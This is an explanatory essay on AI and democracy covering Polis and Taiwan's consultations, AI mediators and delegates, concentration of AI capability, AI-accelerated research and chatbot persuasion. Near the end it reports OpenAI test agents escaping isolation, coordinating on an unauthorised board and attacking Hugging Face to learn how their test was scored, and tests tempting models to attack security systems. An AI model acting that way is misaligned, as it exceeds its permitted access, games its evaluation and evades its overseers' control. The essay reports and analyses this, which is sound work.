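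In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders attribute AI's political importance to its speed, scale, scope and sophistication. An AI that writes summaries no better than a good parliamentary clerk's could still change politics, because no parliament has a clerk for every citizen. But Schneier and Sanders also think AI magnifies the power of whoever uses it, including people who want to weaken democracy.

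The philosopher Mathias Risse thinks AI can greatly strengthen democracy, but only if people make a deliberate effort to use it that way. He compares AI to a road system, which can take people to work or cut a poor district off from jobs, depending on how planners design it. Nuclear power, by contrast, requires an elite to run and guard it whatever anyone intends. The largest models look more like nuclear power, because only a few companies can afford to build them. But Taiwan's Audrey Tang points out that small open-source models can summarise a discussion on a laptop or a phone.

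So far, few people have made that effort. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) lists thirteen possible uses, such as a tool that compares a government's actions with its promises, but considers AI's potential for citizen participation "largely unrealized". The Carnegie Endowment calls the existing projects "diverse, fragmented, and boutique".

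### How Polis works

The best-known tool, Polis, dates from 2012 and doesn't need a language model. An organiser asks a question and supplies some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone, which makes trolling difficult.

The software records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to plot each person's votes as a point on a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike appear close together, and the software divides the participants into two to five groups. It doesn't require anyone's party, age or address.

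To find common ground, Polis estimates, for each group, the chance that a member agrees with a statement. The estimate is the group's agreements plus 1, divided by its votes plus 2, so it is one half before anybody votes. Polis multiplies the groups' estimates to get the statement's score.

Suppose 70 regular Uber passengers and 30 taxi drivers vote on three statements.

| Statement | Passengers who agree | Drivers who agree | Overall agreement | Polis score |
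|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber may charge less than the taxi meter | 68 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 70% | 0.09 |
| The city should limit the number of Uber cars | 7 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 35% | 0.10 |
| Every driver must insure their passengers | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70% | 0.48 |

The first two statements put the passengers and drivers on opposite sides of the map. In an ordinary poll, the first statement, on cheap fares, would tie with the third, on insurance, at 70 per cent. Polis ranks insurance far higher because both groups solidly support it, whereas the drivers' estimate of 0.09 on cheap fares keeps its score low however much the passengers like it.

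A group's size hardly affects the scores. If 700 passengers voted in the same proportions, the scores would barely change. This protects minorities from a large majority, but it also gives a group of five almost as much of a veto as a group of 95. The scores also don't measure how much people care, so a platitude can outscore a serious compromise. Small and colleagues, who developed Polis, say that All Our Ideas, a rival tool that asks people to choose between pairs of statements, is better for setting priorities among ideas that most people like.

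The grouping is also less objective than the map suggests. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations containing about 6.5 million votes. The software always divides participants into at least two groups, so even a public that broadly agreed would seem divided. It also starts each new calculation from the previous one, so the order of events can affect the result. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations where he could make the comparison.

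*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that some people may be placed in a group whose centre is far from their own views, and suggests fairer ways of grouping them. Participants may notice the difference between methods. In a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, cited by Gelauff, people felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, than by the Polis summary.

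### Taiwan's record

In 2014 protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. Volunteer programmers then used Polis as part of vTaiwan, a process they set up for discussing new laws online and in person. Its most famous case is the 2015 consultation on Uber. In an interview for the University of Oxford's *AI and Democracy* (2025), Tang recalls asking people how they felt about Uber, because few of them could have answered a question about sharing-economy policy. Participants agreed that insurance was important and that Uber could charge more at busy times but should not undercut the taxi meter. Nine ideas had more than 85 per cent support in every group, and the government used them to write its rules. Uber still fought the government over licensing, and stopped operating in Taiwan for two months in 2017 after parliament raised the fines.

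Another famous success, an agreement on online alcohol sales in Taiwan, looks doubtful. *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, by the Taiwanese government office PDIS, credits hundreds of vTaiwan participants with producing new rules for these sales within a few weeks in 2016, after years of failed talks. But in August 2022 the Taipei Times (2022) reported that selling alcohol online was still illegal, so the agreement had not become law six years later. Three groups concerned with addiction and drink-driving were campaigning against a proposal to allow it, because they thought children would find it easier to buy alcohol.

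Accounts of what vTaiwan achieved also differ. Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, says that more than 200,000 people helped shape 26 pieces of national legislation, while The Tyee (2020) counted around a dozen laws and regulations in force. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, told the Daily Beast that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018, and that legislators didn't take it seriously because nothing obliged the government to adopt its recommendations. Volunteers now run it without direct government support, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*.

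The government's own petition site, Join, has firmer rules. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, explains that the relevant agencies must give a reasoned response to any proposal with 5,000 supporters. A petition to make menstrual cups easier to buy gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved it in March 2017. Other campaigns failed, including one to change Taiwan's time zone to distinguish it from China. The Tyee found that both sides of that debate wanted to protect the island's autonomy and disagreed only about whether changing the clocks would help.

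In March 2024 the government held a more ambitious consultation, on the fake celebrity adverts that had spread on social media. It texted 200,000 random phone numbers, and thousands of people volunteered to take part. Organisers chose 450 volunteers who together reflected the population, and divided them into 45 online rooms of ten. An AI in each room encouraged quiet people to speak, limited interruptions and summarised the discussion. Participants in one room proposed making platforms pay victims' losses, and those in another suggested slowing the connections of a company that ignored the law. Over 85 per cent of participants supported the resulting measures, and parliament passed a law that July.

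This is the best example of AI-assisted deliberation leading quickly to action, though the details come from Tang, who was the minister responsible. Tang's claim that people in Taiwan no longer see fake adverts is harder to accept, since regulators were still penalising Meta under the new law in 2025. Tang also links the consultations to a rise in government approval from 9 per cent in 2014 to over 70 per cent in 2020. But the first figure is for President Ma Ying-jeou and the second is for his successor, Tsai Ing-wen, who had just won re-election and handled the start of the pandemic well.

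### Testing AI as a mediator

Google DeepMind ran the best-known experiment on AI mediation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in Britain, mostly in groups of about five, each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the draft that did best across these predicted rankings. The members then criticised it, and the system wrote a revised version.

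The studies had 5,734 participants in total. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the revised statements took account of minority criticisms. A virtual citizens' assembly that matched the British population produced similar results.

If people had seen no difference, the machine would have won 50 per cent of the time, so its advantage was modest. The human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. More importantly, the members of each group never talked to each other, and the machine didn't check whether their claims were true. The experiment shows that AI can write a statement that people with different views will accept, but not whether they understood the issue any better. A mediator designed to steer them would also be in a good position to do so.

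Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2023 consultation of about 1,000 Americans, went further by training a model on the result. Participants used Polis to contribute 1,127 statements on how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the public's model did as well as the other on language and maths tests and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

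So letting the public write the rules needn't make a model worse. But the exercise was small for a product with users around the world, and the researchers had to decide how to combine and rephrase the statements.

Later trials have tested whether these methods work outside the laboratory. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county cast over a million votes on about 4,000 ideas for the area's next 25 years. Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise the ideas. The turnout was impressive for local planning, but the exercise had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether it changed people's minds.

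*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls Polis a "minimally reflective process", because people vote on other people's thoughts without having to discuss them. Organisers tried to fix this in a vTaiwan trial described in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). After an online vote on AI regulation revealed five opinion groups, they picked the statements that divided people most and had participants discuss them in person, measuring opinions before and afterwards. Polis therefore helped to set the agenda for the discussion.

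AI tools that help shy or busy people take part in deliberation could put off others who distrust machines. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that respondents were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality.

AI could also improve the discussions people already have. In *AI that unites us*, Tang wants social media to promote posts that appeal across political divides. A 2025 experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested a related idea on 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American election campaign. Over ten days, a language model moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds. Those who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer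 towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but the researchers didn't need the platform's permission, and participants didn't have to attend a meeting.

Gelauff's 2026 data are the best evidence of how much attention people give these tools. A typical first visit to a Polis conversation lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5 per cent of participants returned for a second session. In conversations where the organisers kept adding participants' statements, the median participant voted on just 15 per cent of the available statements. Polis can collect opinions from far more people than any meeting could, but most participants don't spend long thinking about each other's opinions.

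### AI delegates

An AI delegate, like those in Alexander's Parliament of Angels, could do that thinking for a citizen, then negotiate or vote on their behalf. Suppose a council wants to put a bus lane on a shopping street. If one resident cares mainly about parking and another about noise, their delegates could compare hundreds of routes, timetables and parking schemes and find a plan that both prefer to the present arrangement. A less drastic option, which Pournaras and colleagues mention, is for AI to help people choose other voters to represent them, in a system called liquid democracy.

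To act for someone, an AI delegate must first be able to predict what that person wants. *Large language models as agents for augmented democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested this with policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models predicted individuals' choices better than a rule that assumed people agreed with everything their side's candidate proposed, which is a low bar because most voters disagree with their candidate about something. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built an AI version of each person. The AI versions matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later.

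Those results are good enough for opinion research but not for handing over a vote. A delegate that is right 90 per cent of the time on each question, with independent errors, has a 35 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right. Across a whole country, random errors tend to cancel out, but errors in one direction can change the result. If 51 per cent of citizens support a tax and their delegates wrongly count one supporter in twenty as an opponent, recorded support drops to about 48 per cent and the tax fails. Delegates built on the same model could easily share such a bias.

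A delegate that knows a citizen's views would also have to be loyal to that citizen, whichever company built it, and independent auditors would need to check this. Delegates would also need similar abilities. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that when AI agents bargained as buyers and sellers, some models got much better deals than others. If richer citizens could buy better negotiators, the principle of one person, one vote would mean less than it does now.

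An AI delegate would have to ask its owner about new questions instead of guessing, explain its compromises, and let the owner overrule it before a decision became final. Keeping votes secret would be harder, because a delegate that can show its owner how it voted creates a record that an employer or a violent husband could demand to see. The secret ballot was designed to prevent this.

Even a perfect delegate would not satisfy Tang, who told the University of Oxford podcast that sending chatbots to deliberate for us is like sending a robot to the gym to lift our weights. The comparison is persuasive for arguments about values, where people may change their minds by listening, but less so for a bus timetable, which most people would happily leave to someone else. Delegates are therefore more useful for working out the details of a compromise than for deciding what a community should care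 about.

### Who has to listen

Most consultations are only advisory. Decide Madrid, a website for citizens' proposals, attracted almost half a million sign-ups, but Noveck reports that only one of the 28,000 proposals submitted since 2015 became policy. Making the results binding would be worse if it let a few thousand volunteers overrule an elected parliament. A better remedy is to guarantee a serious answer or a public vote. Lin's *The Missing Half of Open Government* points to Taiwan's network of participation officers, civil servants who bring the public and government agencies together. Ireland went further. After an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended legalising abortion, it held a referendum in 2018, and two-thirds of voters agreed. The process depended on a government willing to hold the referendum and did not require AI.

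The people who take part are rarely typical of the population. Random invitations help, and organisers can match a sample to the population by age, sex and region, as Taiwan did in 2024, but they can't make uninterested people volunteer. Polis's scoring gives a group little advantage for turning up in large numbers, but it can't represent a group that doesn't turn up at all. The fairest comparison may be with ordinary government consultations, which lobbyists and well-organised interest groups often dominate.

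Sponsors can also influence the outcome by choosing the question. Gelauff found that organisers typically wrote 23 statements before a conversation began. They rejected nearly half of the statements participants submitted, although large conversations account for much of that total. The software doesn't tell participants when their statements are rejected. Some moderation is needed to remove abuse and duplicates, but organisers could publish their reasons for rejecting statements, let an independent body moderate, and allow petitioners to choose the subject, as Join does. Polis at least lets outsiders check some of this, since its code is public and many organisers release the votes, which allowed Gelauff to study them.

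Better discussion doesn't give people the means to make rulers listen. In the case of vTaiwan, the government became interested in consulting protesters online after they had occupied parliament. The best reply is that people who know what they agree on can make better use of the leverage they have. Tang thinks the 2024 law passed despite lobbying by technology companies because no politician wanted to belong to the "Pro Fraud Party". That threat works on politicians who can lose an election, but a ruler who can't could use the same opinion map to see which groups were close to joining forces against him.

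## Will AI power concentrate or spread?

### What a four-month lead is worth

The faster AI progresses, the larger the capability advantage from a given lead in time. If capability doubles every T months, a lead of L months makes the leader's AI 2<sup>L/T</sup> times as capable as its rival's, so halving the doubling time squares this ratio. With a four-month lead, the leader's AI is twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

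METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much a lead in AI is worth today. When the horizon doubled every seven months, a developer with a four-month lead had AI that could finish tasks about 1.5 times as long as its rival's could. At the latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, the same lead means tasks about 2.2 times as long. When the leader's AI can finish a five-day task, its rival's can finish one that takes a little over two days. That advantage is commercially valuable but not enough to conquer the world.

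The formula assumes that both companies improve at the same rate, which may stop being true once AI does much of the research. If the leader starts out twice as capable as its rival and doubles its capability every two months, while the rival takes four, after a year the leader's AI will be 16 times as capable as the rival's. The formula also leaves out ways for the rival to compensate. It can buy access to the leader's model and train its own on the answers, which lets it catch up faster than it could alone. If it has more chips, it can also run more copies of a weaker model.

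Having twice the capability doesn't mean having twice the power. A twofold lead might give a decisive strategic advantage if it let the leader shut down everyone else's computers, while even a sixteenfold lead might not if the leader still had to spend years building weapons.

### First place keeps changing hands

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median leader has held it for about seven weeks.

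The 17 changes suggest more competition than there is, because the index ranks models, not companies, and counts a change even when a company replaces its own best model. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in 2026, the news site ProPakistani noted that Anthropic had not led for over a year. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro alone runs from about 156 to 167. Often, then, nobody can be sure which company has the best released model, which is evidence that the leaders are close.

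A separate ranking from the firm Artificial Analysis has been just as unsettled. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place from Claude Opus 5.5 in late October 2026. Anthropic took it back on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 to Gemini's 60, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra was fourth with 57.

The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, reasons that if the top model's lead over other models has shrunk from 26 per cent to 6 per cent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. He may be right, but the percentages aren't good evidence for it because the ECI has no natural zero. Calling one model "6 per cent better" is as meaningless as calling 21 degrees Celsius 5 per cent warmer than 20. Prices are better evidence of competition. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German report on Anthropic's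 shares, cites data from Ramp, which issues company credit cards, showing that AI prices fell by about 21 per cent in six weeks.

Open-weight models spread capability further. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and they can't recall it. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index.

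Other measurements give a similar or longer lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that in June the open model GLM-5.2 matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 was already at 60 on the same scale, while GLM-5.2 was at 51. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Popular tests may also understate the lag, since developers can train their models to do well on those tests.

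Followers have needed remarkably little computing power to catch up. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.5, which took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Kimi scored 148 and Grok 147. Epoch calls its Grok figure speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot reached the same level with a small fraction of the computing power. This fits Hanson's view that information leaks and leads shrink.

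So far, capability has spread to a handful of companies in two countries. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. This spread makes a singleton less likely for now, but it gives voters in countries such as Kenya or Portugal no say in what any of the companies does.

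### Chips, money and restricted models

Anyone can download an open model, but running a million copies of it takes a data centre. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers. Companies owned about 40 per cent of their total computing power in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025. About three-quarters of the 2025 total was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. These shares are approximate because the sample covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

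Different companies and governments control these bottlenecks, so an AI developer can't easily act alone. TSMC could refuse to make a company's chips, and the Dutch government could stop ASML from exporting its machines. But the organisations that check each other this way are very large, and a new competitor would need permission or cooperation from most of them.

It would also need a lot of money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial share sale in history. Its third-quarter revenue was almost $17 billion, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. In the week to 15 November, Anthropic and OpenAI together received about 96 per cent of the spending on AI computing that Ramp recorded. Ramp's customers include many technology firms and don't represent the whole economy. Still, two sellers have evidently taken nearly all of this market despite falling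 prices.

Companies also withhold their models' most dangerous abilities. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI initially gave its most advanced security abilities only to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), these included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name.

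Restricting some models to selected customers has become normal practice. In November OpenAI limited another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in testing it had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public but offers Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, only to selected companies.

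The time defenders have to fix flaws before criminals get similar tools depends on how far open models lag behind the restricted one. If the lag in hacking is four months, as it is overall, anyone could download an equivalent four months after the restricted model appears, and the restriction would concentrate power only briefly. If open developers fall further behind, or governments stop them from publishing, a few companies and their chosen customers could keep the advantage for years.

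Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, Amodei wrote in October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three more models between July and October and had released none of them by the time of METR's assessment. Epoch's four-month lag is based on released models, so it understates how far ahead the companies are internally.

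### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In September Anthropic published an index measuring its own AI's share of the company's AI research and development. Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work, up from under 1 per cent in February, as Campbell reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify it. The index doesn't show how much faster the research went, because many of the tasks Claude led may not have been causing delays.

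Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research changed within three months. In August it told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version of the same report in which Anthropic was less certain. The central estimate there was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers the model's safety tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) says the card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

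METR's November estimate that the pace had roughly doubled agrees with Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up.

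On 9 November, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 said the model did not meet the company's threshold for doubling the pace of progress, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the company's overall direction. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi) that Anthropic can't confidently say its internal use of an early version of the model falls short of the threshold, because METR had tested that version and it was better at AI research than the released one.

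Whether AI is causing the speed-up matters more for democracy than the small difference between 1.9 and 2.1, because a speed-up caused by AI could lead to further speed-ups. The pace has roughly doubled before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that frontier models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, around the time companies learned to train models to reason at length. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

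Anthropic's staff believe the effect on their own work is far larger. Those using the best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. But in a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Those programmers used much weaker tools, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

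Even if the staff are right, a twelvefold gain in some tasks could mean only a twofold gain overall. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. If AI did its half instantly, the project would go twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of AI-written code had become Anthropic's bottleneck by June 2026. An intelligence explosion requires AI to take over such slow steps too. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding.

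The leader's advantage grows only if its rivals can't speed up in the same way. OpenAI seems to be getting some help from AI too. According to Epoch AI, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed a very large piece of programming rose from about 2 per cent to 8 per cent in a year. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions by saying that the missing details might give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, Anthropic has methods its rivals lack and is trying to keep them to itself.

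Anthropic has also begun to slow itself down. Under a rule Amodei announced on 30 November, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days. If a new model arrived every six weeks, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most a third, and a 90-day wait could more than triple it. The real effect would be smaller because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps the rule, or whether work it calls safety research is really exempt. A wait at one company would also help its rivals catch up, which would spread power even if it didn't improve safety.

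### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society, but over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and the slow process of adopting those products and reorganising work around them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took about forty years. Hospitals, banks and courts have particular reason to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm.

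If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions have time to adapt. Legislators can see what goes wrong in the first hospitals or tax offices to use a system, and change the law before the rest follow. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power to change the world, which depends on what people let it do. They oppose keeping AI in a few hands for safety's sake because this would create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient to misuse.

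American companies have bought AI much faster than factories bought electric motors. Among Ramp's customers, about 10 per cent paid for Claude at the start of 2025, 20 per cent at the start of 2026 and 44.8 per cent by late November. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that buying a product is easier than reorganising a company around it. They cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

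More recent figures still partly support them. According to Ramp, one per cent of companies provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so most customers probably use AI lightly. Customers' spending on Anthropic's computing grew by only 0.5 per cent in October, although use may have grown faster because prices fell. Use also varies between countries. In September 2025 Anthropic found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as their share of the working-age population would predict, and people in Nigeria 0.2 times as much, a 23-fold difference per person.

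But slow adoption doesn't help institutions that adapt even more slowly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that the governance frameworks and education systems built around AI are struggling to keep up with it.

A more serious gap in the argument is that most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weak inside an AI company. Its employees are keen to use AI and good at it, no regulator has to approve each new use, and computers can check much of the work. Programming has changed quickly for the same reasons, and Anthropic's coding tool alone accounts for 4.5 per cent of all public code contributions on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. Hackers can also use AI against targets that have not adopted it. AI could therefore be a normal technology in hospitals but not in AI research or cyberattacks, the areas where a small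 group could most easily gain power over everyone else.

### Separate agents acting together

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking problems when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

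The agents in this attack behaved much like a single organisation for a few days, though no one had ordered it and no company was using them to gain power. Anyone who hopes that large numbers of AI systems will check each other has to explain why they wouldn't cooperate against the people in charge, especially when one company has trained them all to pursue high scores.

The incident is weaker evidence about agents from rival companies, whose aims might conflict. Even among OpenAI's agents, roughly 500 didn't take part. Training can also make a difference. OpenAI later built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned problem. With its safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed the tests and reported the results itself, and a model might behave better in them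 than among a thousand copies of itself.

### Findings that would favour each picture

Better measurements could move this dispute forward in the next year or two.

| What to measure | Would favour concentration | Would favour spread |
|---|---|---|
| First place on capability indexes | One company holds it for a year or more | Several companies keep taking it from each other |
| The open-model lag if the pace of progress doubles | It stays at four months or grows | It falls to two months or less |
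| Internal models | They move further ahead of anything the public can use | Companies release them within weeks |
| Speed-ups from AI research | One company gets much more from AI than its rivals do | Rivals soon get similar gains |
| Agents from different developers | They cooperate against their users | They detect and report each other's misconduct |

Open models can fall further behind in capability even if their lag holds steady at four months. If the doubling time for capability halves while the lag stays the same, the ratio between the leaders' capability and the followers' is squared. Followers would have to halve their lag to keep that ratio constant. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag has risen from three months to four, which is slightly worse for pluralists, though the timing of a few releases could easily explain a one-month change.

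## Will citizens still judge for themselves?

Even if several companies keep competing to build the best AI, most citizens could end up taking their political opinions from the same few assistants. Elections could still be free and honestly counted, but the results would reflect less of what people had worked out for themselves. This could happen quickly, through persuasion, or slowly, as people stop forming their own views because an assistant supplies them.

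### What independent judgement adds

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a question has a right answer, each voter is more likely than not to find it, and voters make their mistakes independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, because many individual mistakes cancel out. If 101 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

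But if all 101 follow one adviser, they are right only as often as the adviser is. Surprisingly few followers are enough to cause most of the harm, or to bring most of the benefit if the adviser is good.

| Voters who follow the adviser | Majority is right if the adviser is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if the adviser is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| 20 of 101 | 59% | 95% |
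| All 101 | 55% | 95% |

Twenty followers matter so much because they all vote the same way. The other 81 voters typically split about 45 to 36, so a bloc of 20 usually decides the result.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that people should always trust their own judgement. An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time about whether a new drug is safe would be more reliable than the crowd. But many political questions have no right answer. Even when one exists, being right doesn't give anyone the authority to rule, as Estlund argued about experts. Voters who all rely on one adviser also have no independent way to notice if its advice gets worse or its owner starts to slant it.

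Voters have never been fully independent, since they listen to parties, newspapers and friends. AI weakens their collective judgement only if it makes their mistakes more alike or more frequent than those influences already do.

### How far a conversation can move a voter

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,306 Americans exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot, when it discussed policy, moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before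 their 2025 elections moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed legalising psychedelic drugs. Perhaps this was because few of them had firm opinions about it, whereas most Americans had long since made up their minds about Trump.

The American conversations also changed how people said they would vote. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. More than a month later, about a third of each person's initial change in preference typically remained. But the average preferences of the two groups no longer differed significantly, partly because the effect had shrunk and fewer people had responded to the follow-up.

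The chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. This should ease the common fear that AI will win by finding each voter's psychological weak spot. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

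An AI's claims needn't be true to persuade people. With every setting chosen to maximise persuasion, an AI moved people by an estimated 16 points, but about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also used training to raise the effect of a small open model, which many people could run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o.

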